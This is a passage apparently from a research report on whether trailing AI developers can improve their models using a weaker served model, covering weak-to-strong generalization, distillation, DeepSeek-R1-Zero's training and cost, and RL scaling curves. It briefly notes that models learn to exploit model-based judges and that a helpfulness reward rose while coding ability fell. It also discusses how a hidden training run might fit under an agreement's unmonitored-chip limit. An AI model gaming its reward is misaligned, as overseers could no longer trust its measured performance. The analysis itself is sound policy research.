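Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this case at OpenAI because they wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used a weak model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. For each task they trained three models:

1. **The weak supervisor.** They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples.
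2. **The strong student.** They fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones.
3. **The ceiling.** They fine-tuned the same large model on correct answers instead.

Their measure, the performance gap recovered (PGR), is

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 60%. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would have a PGR of zero.

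The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. The students almost always beat their supervisors, but the margin varied a lot between tasks.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions with two possible answers | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the labels |
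| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size | Passing the labels through two models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the task's text without labels |

The confidence reward raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80% when the gap between the models was largest. It helped less, or did harm, when the models were close in size. No method worked well on all three tasks.

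### Why a student can beat its teacher

Burns and colleagues propose that the student already has the ability and that training on the labels only brings it out. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably also has some internal sense of whether the code does what the user asked, so the labels only need to indicate that this is the question to answer. In line with this, on many language tasks the largest models did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on correct answers.

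The student also learns some of the teacher's mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language questions, but finding that peak requires correct answers. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, perhaps because a small model's errors follow patterns that are hard for a large model to reproduce.

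*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) offers another explanation, based on the two models answering different questions correctly. In its example, a student with 60% accuracy could train on a teacher with 70% accuracy and reach 75%. If the two models' mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right on 88% of questions, so the student can reach 75% by learning to answer some of the questions only the teacher got right while still answering most of those it already got right. If the student was right only where the teacher was also right, combining them could give at most 70%. By this reasoning, a weaker served model can still be useful to a stronger student if it makes different mistakes.

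For a recipient, PGR can be misleading because it measures improvement from the teacher's score rather than the student's starting score. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) report in *Trust Functions* that a 13-billion-weight OLMo-2 model was trained on multiple-choice answers from a 1-billion-weight model that got 43.1% right. The student scored 73.8% before training and 74.7% after, while training on correct answers would have raised its score to 81.2%. The PGR is 83%, even though the training added less than one point. When improvement is measured from the student's starting score, as Uzunoğlu and colleagues prefer, the student achieved only 12% of the possible gain.

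Burns and colleagues also point out that the initial training data for their student models included human-level work on these tasks, so the models already had an ability that could be drawn out. Abilities that no one has demonstrated in writing may be harder to draw out.

### Choosing which of the weak model's answers to trust

The OLMo-2 student gained so little because it trained on randomly selected answers from the teacher. Uzunoğlu and colleagues then tried to select the correct ones with a trust function, a small neural network that estimates the probability that an answer is right from the teacher's internal activations at the answer's last token. They trained this network on questions with known answers, applied it to different questions in the same format, and kept the answers it rated highest.

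| Answers used to train the 13-billion-weight OLMo-2 student | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.8% |
| Random selection of the weak teacher's answers | 74.7% |
| Answers on which two weak teachers agreed | 76.7% |
| Answers rated highly by public reward models | 78.4% |
| Answers rated highly by the trust function | 80.9% |
| Correct answers | 81.2% |

A recipient with only the teacher's text could not use the trust function, which needs the teacher's activations. It could instead filter the text by checking whether two models agree or by downloading a reward model, which is trained to score answers, but these filters are less dependable. With a Qwen3 student of 14 billion weights, neither did noticeably better than random selection.

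Selection also matters when the teacher supplies full solutions. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports that a strong model trained on all of Llama2-7B's solutions scored 42.4%. Keeping only solutions with correct final answers raised this to 54.2%, and a selection method that didn't use the answer key reached 53.7%. With two other weak teachers, the same method achieved at least roughly three-quarters of the gain from selecting with the answer key.

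On chess puzzles, the largest student learned more from a weak teacher's filtered answers than from official solutions. The teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, solved 6.9% of the test puzzles. A 14-billion-weight student scored 44.1% after training on the teacher's moves that the trust function kept, and 39.9% after training on the same number of official solutions. About 95% of the kept moves matched the official ones. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the rest with official moves, the student still scored 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the filter's choice of puzzles. The filter favoured easier puzzles, but choosing easier puzzles at random didn't help the larger students.

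They then built a chain in which each student became the teacher of a larger one. The last model, with 14 billion weights, scored 48.2%. Each student was a larger model that someone had already trained on a vast amount of text, so the chain only resembles bootstrapping. A recipient could extend such a chain only as far as the largest model it could download or build. The students solved no puzzles before this training, so the experiment mainly tests how well weak labels bring out an ability that the students had never used.

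### Transferring what a small model has learned

A weak model can also help a stronger one produce an answer without changing the stronger model's weights. In *Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a small model take turns adding to a chain of reasoning, and one of them writes the final answer. Reinforcement learning updates only the other copy, which learns to write reasoning that helps its partner. *Allspark* then replaces the partner with a stronger model.

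Working with a weaker model lowered Qwen3-4B's score on a set of mathematics problems, but by less when the weaker model had been trained with the new method. Qwen3-4B solved 96.9% of the problems alone. It solved 93.0% when it took turns with an untrained 1.7-billion-weight model, 89.8% with one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and 96.1% with one trained with the new method. On logic questions, the new method raised Qwen3-4B's score from 81.2% to 82.8%, a gain of only two questions out of 128.

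The gains were larger on 96 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract pattern-finding. Help from a smaller model in the same family raised the best score of Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights, from 78.1% to 81.6%. The same helper raised the score of Kimi K2.6, a model from a different developer, by 11.5 points. Part of this may be because the two-model procedure asked for a final answer whenever the reasoning reached its length limit, while the model working alone had to stop and answer unprompted.

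A recipient could reverse the roles in this method by training its own small model to guide a stronger served model. The combined system would be better than the served model alone, and the provider's weights would never change. But the provider would have to let the recipient continue a half-written chain of reasoning, which a text interface may not allow.

Liang and colleagues also describe several 2026 methods that compare a small model's token probabilities before and after reinforcement learning and use the difference to train a larger model. A recipient could use them to do some of its expensive reinforcement learning on a small model. It would need both versions' probabilities, so these methods are better suited to models it holds itself than to one it can access only through text.

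### Many cheap samples or a few expensive ones

Weak models have another advantage, which is that they are cheap to run. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, compared teachers at equal cost instead of with equal numbers of samples. The compute needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so if the strong model has P_strong weights and the weak one P_weak, the same budget buys

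samples from weak = (P_strong / P_weak) × samples from strong.

Google's Gemma2-9B can therefore write three solutions with the compute Gemma2-27B needs for one. Suppose the larger model solves a problem 30% of the time and the smaller one 15%. Three attempts by the smaller model have a 39% chance of including a correct solution, compared with 30% for one attempt by the larger model. The smaller model's three attempts would have the better chance at any success rate above about 11%.

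The researchers sampled solutions to MATH and GSM8K problems and discarded those with wrong final answers. The table gives the smaller model's results relative to the larger one's at equal compute, first with three samples per problem from the smaller model and one from the larger, then with thirty and ten.

| Measure | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: problems with at least one correct solution | 11 and 6 points higher | 8 and 1 points higher |
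| Variety: different correct solutions per problem | 86% and 125% more | 134% and 158% more |
| False positives: correct answers with faulty reasoning | 7 points higher | 2 points higher |

The researchers then fine-tuned models on each set. Students weaker than both teachers did better with the smaller model's solutions. So did Gemma2-27B, whose accuracy on MATH was a relative 4% to 6% higher than when it trained on its own solutions. In a similar experiment with Llama models, an 8-billion-weight model scored 38.2% after training on a 3-billion-weight model's solutions and 36.4% after training on its own, a difference of nine problems in 500. The extra false positives did no visible harm, since the trained models used faulty reasoning about equally often with either set.

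This is direct evidence that a weaker model's output can improve a stronger one more than the stronger model's own output does, but the result depends on the budget and on having an answer key. When each model produced one sample per problem, the larger model's data was better. It was also slightly better when there was no answer key. Without the key, over 65% of the Gemma solutions were wrong, and about 25% were still wrong after another model had judged them. Results on programming problems were mixed, especially with larger budgets, when the two models solved about the same number of training problems.

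Bansal and colleagues also compared two Google models available through an API in 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro cost 35 times as much per token as Gemini 1.5 Flash, so they compared one Pro solution per problem with 35 from Flash. Flash solved 81% of the training problems and Pro solved 61%, and all three student models improved more when trained on Flash's solutions. Even five Flash solutions per problem, at about a seventh of the cost, produced better models than one from Pro. A provider that serves only its cheaper, older model may therefore not make distillation much harder on problems that have an answer key.

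### When another model's text makes the student worse

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, found that a model can get worse at programming when it is fine-tuned on answers from a model that programs well. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which had already been through extensive post-training, on answers that GPT-OSS-120B, a large public model from OpenAI, gave to 80,000 programming questions. Qwen3-8B's scores fell on all four coding benchmarks, three of which appear below.

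| Training data for Qwen3-8B | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 25.4% | 18.8% |
| The student's own answers, with the teacher choosing the best of five | 54.6% | 26.1% | 18.3% |
| The teacher's answers | 41.3% | 22.1% | 8.7% |
| Answers written jointly by teacher and student | 62.9% | 36.7% | 25.4% |

Huang and colleagues blame a mismatch in style. Models from different developers use different connecting phrases, such as "Okay, let's see" or "Alternatively", and learning the teacher's phrasing disrupts habits that the student relies on. In the joint answers, the student wrote these phrases and the teacher wrote the steps that solve the problem. The models took turns producing up to 20 tokens, and a small classifier cut each turn off where that model's part should end. The student improved even though the teacher wrote more than three-quarters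 of the tokens in these answers.

Style may not be the whole explanation. The researchers didn't remove wrong answers from the training data. The teacher also tended to reason longer, and the researchers limited the student's reasoning to 40,000 tokens in the tests, so some of the lost points may come from unfinished answers.

The student's earlier training seems to matter more than which model is the teacher. Qwen3-8B-Base, which had not been through the same post-training, improved when trained on the teacher's answers, but reached only about 7% on OJBench. The post-trained version fell to 8.7% after the same training. Their scores ended up close, possibly because the new data overwrote most of what post-training had added. The Gemma students may have done well when trained on another model's solutions because they were base models, with no post-training to overwrite.

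Even models from the same family can be mismatched. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 2.8 points lower on OJBench when trained on joint answers made with Qwen3-8B than when trained on answers it had helped to write. So a recipient that has already post-trained its own model can't assume that adding the served model's text to the training data is harmless.

### Students that slightly pass their teachers

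On-policy distillation avoids much of this mismatch by having the student write the answers. At each token, the training software looks at the continuations the student considers most likely and compares the student's probability for each, p_S, with the teacher's, p_T. A continuation v gets a positive score if the teacher rates it more highly than the student does:

score(v) = w(v) × log(p_T(v) / p_S(v)),

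where w(v) is the student's share of probability among those continuations. Nobody has to supply correct answers. But if the student doesn't consider the teacher's preferred continuation at all, it gets no direct push towards it, so the method has a coverage problem of its own.

In *Ask to Distill*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of the student to write questions on which the teacher's predictions differ from the student's but still favour continuations that the student could plausibly produce. They then used those questions for on-policy distillation. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B with a later version of the same model as its teacher.

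| Benchmark | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 21.6% | 35.9% | 33.7% |
| MBPP+ | 68.8% | 68.5% | 72.0% |
| APPS, introductory | 46.4% | 64.0% | 65.6% |
| APPS, interview | 19.1% | 36.0% | 41.0% |
| APPS, competition | 8.8% | 15.9% | 19.7% |
| CodeContests | 7.3% | 17.0% | 18.8% |

The student outscored its teacher on LiveCodeBench by about seven problems out of 342 and scored lower on the other five tests. Students also outscored their teachers on some mathematics tests, in one case by 14 points on a set of 40 problems. But across seven pairs of models, no student had a higher average score than its teacher. Distillation seems to bring a student's scores close to its teacher's, with some slightly above and more below.

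A better teacher didn't always help. Sun and colleagues replaced the weaker teacher, which averaged 41.8%, with a 30-billion-weight model that averaged 50.0%, and the same student then averaged 35.7% instead of 39.6%. Two more rounds with the stronger teacher added half a point on the three benchmarks they tracked. The method also needs the teacher's token probabilities for text the student wrote, which a provider that returns only text doesn't supply.

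### What the served model adds once the student has caught up

Uzunoğlu and colleagues' mathematics experiment comes closest to testing one student with teachers of different strengths. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on problems without answers, with a teacher's final answers as the answer key. The last two columns give Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME, which was 18.9% before training.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy on AIME | Student trained on trusted answers | Student trained on correct answers |
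|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.3% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.9% | 27.9% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, the student itself | 18.9% | 27.4% | 28.4% |

The teacher's strength made almost no difference. Although the training problems were easier for the teachers than AIME, only 69% of the smallest teacher's trusted answers were right. Random selections of the teachers' answers worked nearly as well, scoring 26.0% to 27.2%. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from the student's own practice, which needed only a roughly correct answer key. The result with the Qwen3-8B teacher shows that the student could have produced that answer key itself.

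The served model is therefore most valuable while the recipient's own model is weaker, because it supplies ability that the recipient lacks. When the two are about equal, it can offer different knowledge and a second opinion, which help to the extent that the models make different mistakes. If the recipient's model is stronger, the served model mainly provides cheap attempts and rough labels, which a small public model could often provide instead, so cutting off access at that stage would do the recipient little harm. A provider that wants to limit what a recipient can learn from its model would have to act before the recipient has collected enough answers to catch up.

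## Large training runs by developers behind the frontier

Once a recipient's model has caught up with the served model, most further improvement has to come from its own practice against a verifier. Most of the experiments so far tested this on models with 32 billion weights or fewer, but developers without the best model have also trained much larger models this way. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

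### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek released R1-Zero in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe its training in *DeepSeek-R1*, and in September *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model that has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

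Guo and colleagues gave the model no worked solutions. In each training step it wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and GRPO made the better attempts at each question more likely. An attempt earned one reward for a correct final answer and an equally weighted one for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Software checked answers against a key and ran the model's programs on test cases. They did not use another model as the judge, because they had found that models learn to exploit such judges in large runs.

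The model wrote about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with a single attempt per problem, and reached 86.7% when the majority answer from several attempts was used. On the hardest of the five levels in the MATH dataset, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

The model's answers also became much longer. Words associated with checking, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent, although the rewards depended only on the answer and the format. Guo and colleagues at first cut attempts off at 32,768 tokens. When they doubled this limit after 8,200 steps, the answers' length and accuracy both jumped.

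More attempts alone would probably not have produced the same result. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this kind of training, scored 9.3% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and only 13.4% with a majority vote among 64 attempts. On another set of competition problems, it wrote about 700 tokens per problem, while DeepSeek-R1, a later model from the same project, wrote about 8,800. But a majority vote misses correct answers that are rare, so this comparison doesn't settle the earlier dispute over pass@k.

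### How much of the gap the training closed

DeepSeek had already turned the base model behind R1-Zero into an ordinary chatbot, DeepSeek-V3, so the difference between the two comes from post-training. OpenAI's o1 was the leading reasoning model of the time and is the reference point for how far behind DeepSeek was.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
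| AIME 2024, mathematics | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| LiveCodeBench, competition programming | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot, editing code in several languages | 49.6% | 12.2% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 24.9% | 30.3% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

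R1-Zero closed almost all of the gap in mathematics and science and half of it in competition programming. It closed only about a quarter of the gap in factual knowledge, probably because a model doesn't learn new facts by practicing reasoning. Its low score on Aider may be due to poor instruction-following, since it also scored much lower than V3 on a separate instruction-following test. Guo and colleagues took o1's scores from official reports, so the testing conditions may differ.

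To make the model more useful, Guo and colleagues then built DeepSeek-R1 in several stages. They collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct attempts, had people and V3 rewrite them in a more readable style, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the result. After a round of reinforcement learning, this model produced about 600,000 reasoning samples that passed a check. They added about 200,000 samples for tasks such as writing and translation, fine-tuned V3-Base again on the whole set, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

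This amounts to a second pass through the loop, with help from people and another model. It added 16 points on LiveCodeBench but only 1.9 on AIME 2024, which is less than one problem out of 30. Fine-tuning on the rewritten attempts first lowered the AIME score to 59.0%, and most of the improvement from later stages made up for that drop.

Reworded versions of some AIME 2024 problems may have been in V3-Base's training data, and DeepSeek's filter would not have caught them. AIME 2025 is a better test because its problems appeared after the training. On average, V3 solved 3.3 of the 15 problems there, R1 solved 11.3 and o1 solved 12.0. Memorised problems therefore can't explain most of the gain.

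Guo and colleagues say they did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt takes so long to check. When they also trained with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, so they used that model only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. So DeepSeek got its largest gains on tasks where a program could check the answer quickly.

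### What the run cost

Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. That is 101,000 GPU-hours, which cost about $202,000 at $2 each. The additional stages for R1 brought the total to $294,000.

Training the starting model cost far more than the reinforcement learning. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of the compute DeepSeek used for the starting model's initial training. At the same hourly price, that initial training would have cost over $5 million. A recipient that can download a comparable base model doesn't have to pay for it.

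These figures also leave out failed runs and experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers, over periods ending in 2025. A recipient following a published method could skip some of the experiments but would still need to budget for more than the final run.

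R1-Zero's reinforcement learning may have been within the limits in the MIRI draft. An H800 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at ordinary training precision. Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently, and Denain and Wu assume that it achieves at most about 20% of that speed. At that rate, the whole run would have used at most about 7 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the draft's post-training limit of 10²³. The estimate is rough, and a run of this size would still need approval.

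A recipient could not repeat the run on the 16 chips that the draft leaves unmonitored, because the model would not fit in their memory. At two bytes per weight, the weights alone take up about 1,340 gigabytes, and 16 H100s with the usual 80 gigabytes each have 1,280 gigabytes in total. A hidden run would therefore have to use a smaller model. Even if the original model fitted, repeating the run would take about nine months.

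### Other models' text in the starting data

R1-Zero learned from its own attempts, but its starting model, V3-Base, may have learned from other developers' models. Guo and colleagues say they trained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add generated text, but they acknowledge that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on output from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers told the *Nature* referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples.

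If V3-Base had absorbed solutions from a stronger model, reinforcement learning might only have made the model use them more often. Guo and colleagues say that the base model can write plausible solutions because its training data contains a large amount of mathematics and code, and that reinforcement learning can then select from those solutions.

To test this explanation, they ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B. That model came out in August 2024, a month before o1, so its training data could not have included text from o1 or later reasoning models. After about 10,000 steps, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the version with ordinary post-training.

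So the loop can work without a reasoning model's output in the starting data. But the control experiment's starting data may still have included ordinary solutions written by older models such as GPT-4, and the gain on AIME 2024 was 14 points, far less than R1-Zero's 62. The experiment can't show how much of R1-Zero's improvement depended on what V3-Base had learned from the web.

This uncertainty matters less for a recipient than for the scientific question. The recipient can also train on the web, which now contains much more model-written text than when DeepSeek used it, and could add text from the served model. R1-Zero is therefore good evidence of what a developer behind the frontier can achieve with the data now available, but weaker evidence of what a model can achieve without any help from stronger ones.

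### A smaller model gained more from distillation

Guo and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with distillation on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. They trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science, and fine-tuned the other on the 800,000 samples they had collected for R1, without any reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
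|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B after its own reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B after training on R1's samples | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The distilled copy scored higher on every test and needed much less training, since the other copy had to generate more than five million attempts. The samples averaged about 5,400 tokens and totaled 4.3 billion, and the distilled copy was trained on the full set two or three times. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, this training took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or one-fifth of the amount that the MIRI draft allows without permission. That figure excludes generating the samples, which the teacher's developer had already paid for.

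A recipient with text access and a model of its own would therefore probably distil first. But all six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored below R1 on AIME 2024. Guo and colleagues expect that reinforcement learning after distillation would raise the scores substantially, but they didn't try it. They conclude that progress beyond the best existing models may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

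The quality of the base model also limits reinforcement learning. In early experiments on models with 7 and 16 billion weights, DeepSeek got no meaningful improvement on AIME. The models' answers grew longer but became repetitive. The same training worked on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion weights. Qwen2-Math-7B did improve despite its small size, perhaps because its developer had specialised it for mathematics. This dependence on the base model fits the earlier results on coverage.

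### How gains level off as a run gets longer

A recipient planning such a run would want to know how much its model would improve with more compute. Khatri and colleagues at Meta and several universities studied this using more than 400,000 GPU-hours on chips newer than DeepSeek's. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 52,000 mathematics problems and measured its average accuracy on 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of training.

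After an initial quick rise, accuracy followed an S-shaped curve. If R₀ is the starting accuracy, accuracy after an amount C of compute is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ).

A is the ceiling the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which it has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 30%, its ceiling is 60%, and B is 2, close to the value for the best method in one of the comparisons. It reaches 45% at C_mid, 54% with twice as much compute, 58% with four times as much and 59.5% with eight times as much, so any further compute can add at most half a point.

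In the largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict the next 50,000. The predicted ceiling was 64.5%, and accuracy leveled off near 65%. But the prediction depends on choosing the right kind of curve. When they fitted a power law, the usual choice for initial training, to the same part of the run, it gave a ceiling of 100%. Leaving out a few thousand more of the early hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 74%.

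*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the levelling-off usually appears only late, beyond the budgets of most developers. Before then, a simpler formula fits about as well:

R(C) = R₀ + b log(C / C_ref),

where C_ref is a reference amount of compute and b is the gain each time compute grows by a fixed factor. This formula has no ceiling. Both formulas predicted mathematics scores reliably up to twice the compute used for fitting, but did less well on programming and planning. The early part of a recipient's run would therefore tell an observer roughly what the next doubling will bring, but not where the gains will end.

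### What raises the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues tested which choices change the ceiling and which only change how quickly a model approaches it.

| Change to the training | Effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rose from 52% to 61% |
| Newer formulas for turning rewards into weight changes, in place of DAPO's | Ceiling rose by a large margin |
| Allowing about 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
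| More problems per update | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| A larger model | Much higher ceiling |
| Generating attempts continuously while the weights change | Similar ceiling, reached sooner |
| Different ways of scaling the advantages | Little difference |

The effect of each choice depends on the rest of the method. After combining the best choices, Khatri and colleagues reversed them one at a time. Most of these runs had similar ceilings, within the two-point margin of error, and differed mainly in speed. For example, the more precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model in the combined method but helped a larger model. Several choices can apparently prevent the same instability, so a developer doesn't need to get every detail right.

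Better methods spread easily once published, and they would raise a recipient's performance ceiling at almost no cost. A larger model is harder to get under an agreement that limits initial training. In tests by Khatri and colleagues, the larger Llama-4 Scout surpassed the 8-billion-weight model's final performance with one-sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute. A recipient restricted to small base models might never make up the difference through longer training.

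The ceiling also applies only to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. Khatri and colleagues lengthened their runs by repeating the same problems, so they did not test whether a steady supply of new problems would raise the ceiling. The overfitting in ReST-EM suggests that it might, in which case the ceiling would depend partly on how many good tasks a developer can afford.

Extra compute may also improve performance more when a model uses it to answer questions than when developers use it for training. The philosopher Toby Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On AIME, about 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 33% to 66%, while 100 times as much compute per answer raised it from 20% to 80%. At that rate, matching the gain from compute per answer would take 10,000 times as much training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*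 (2026) calls the evidence thin because the charts have few points and no numbers on their compute axes. It also notes that the method of Khatri and colleagues improved more than twice as fast as GRPO in their comparison, so the compute needed for training depends heavily on the method.

Compute spent on training can also make compute spent on answering more useful, since training taught R1-Zero to make good use of long answers. A recipient with a bootstrapped model might therefore pay more for each answer. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year, so this obstacle would be temporary.

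### Starting from a model that has already had this training

R1-Zero's gain was so large partly because V3-Base had not been through any reinforcement learning. A trailing model served under an agreement would probably be a finished product that its provider had already put through a similar process. In the numerical example above, a model whose provider had stopped at four times C_mid would be at 58%. If the recipient doubled the compute with the same problems and methods, the model would gain about one percentage point.

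To gain more, the recipient would have to change something that limits the model's performance, such as the problems, the length of the attempts or the method. R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME and much higher on LiveCodeBench, which suggests that a second round of training helps most where the model still has much room to improve. A recipient might therefore improve a finished model more by training it on a neglected skill than by repeating the provider's training in mathematics.

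The leading developers kept investing in reinforcement learning after their first reasoning models. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. The increases suggest that the developers expected further gains, but don't show how large the gains were or how much came from new tasks.

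A recipient with its own base model can instead run the whole process from the beginning, as DeepSeek did, and get the large first gain. If its base is about as good as the one behind the served model, the result may only match the served model. To surpass it, the recipient needs a better base, better tasks or better methods than the provider had.

### Comparing the gains with the frontier's lead

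Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that models with public weights were about four months behind the frontier. The frontier has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, so a four-month gap is about five points. OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 matched it on several tests four months later.

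The frontier would rise by about seven points during a six-month project, so a recipient that begins five points behind would need to gain about 12 to catch up. It would need only five if the agreement had frozen the frontier. A recipient whose served model trails by a year would need about 22 if the frontier kept moving.

DeepSeek's R1 scored 41 points higher than V3 on AIME 2024 but only five higher on SimpleQA, so the effect on a combined score depends on which tests it includes. The results show that one round of reasoning training can close a gap in particular subjects, but not whether it would add five points or 12 to a model's score on the index.

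The frontier could also start moving faster if better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) estimates that each extra point on Epoch's index has recently made AI research about 9% more productive. It calculates that this figure would have to be at least 15% for progress to accelerate without any growth in staff or compute. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising, but stress that both the data and the model are uncertain. Even at 9%, a developer with a five-point lead would be about one and a half times as productive in research as a follower with the same staff and chips. A recipient would have to overcome that advantage as well as the original gap.

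### Why the record of releases can't isolate bootstrapping

The four-month lag reflects all the ways developers behind the frontier catch up, and Denain and Wu list several that don't involve bootstrapping. A follower can read publications, hear rumours, train on a leading model's output, or study that model's behaviour to work out how it was built. It can also save money just by knowing that something is possible.

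Distillation is the hardest of these to rule out. Denain and Wu report Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's model. That is about 16 times the number of samples that DeepSeek used to train its distilled models. Denain and Wu also mention Andon Labs' finding that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but they give it little weight because the model could have learned this from the web.

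Denain and Wu looked at the companies' spending for signs of catching up. A follower that learns from the leaders should need fewer experiments and could use a larger share of its compute for final training runs. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would also fall to about 12%. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

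Developers of open-weight models have continued to expand reinforcement learning in 2026. Xiaomi's report on its latest model, *MiMo-V2.6* (Qiao, Hua and colleagues, 2026), is subtitled "Scaling Reinforcement Learning Towards Self-Improvement". But a new model can score higher than its predecessor because of a new base model, more data, text from a stronger model, better training methods or reinforcement learning on its own attempts, and its leaderboard rank does not separate these causes.

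To isolate the last of these, a developer would have to keep the base model fixed and test it before and after training. DeepSeek did this with V3-Base, but only on individual benchmarks, and V3-Base's own training data may have included text from stronger models. A closer test for trailing models would start with a finished reasoning model, exclude all text from stronger models, and measure the result on tasks well outside the training set.

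## Interviews, prices and audits: how scarce good tasks and verifiers are

In most of the experiments so far, progress depended on enough tasks of the right difficulty and a verifier that marked the answers correctly. Self-play stalled when it ran out of useful tasks, and DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking took too long. A recipient with a trainable model and enough chips would still need to get tasks and verifiers.

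### What developers buy and what they pay

Many developers now buy tasks from specialist companies. Most of this market is private, so for an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people, nine by call and nine in writing, from companies that sell environments, leading AI developers and newer developers. The sample is small, and sellers benefit if buyers think good tasks are scarce, but a researcher at one of the newer developers confirmed the usual price range.

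An environment might be a copy of Airbnb's website with realistic listings. A task might ask for the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates. The model clicks and types to use the site, and a grader checks its answer. One such copy can support hundreds of tasks. A programming environment more often contains a single task, such as a bug to fix in a particular version of a project, with a test suite as the grader.

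| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with one seller | Often six or seven figures a quarter |
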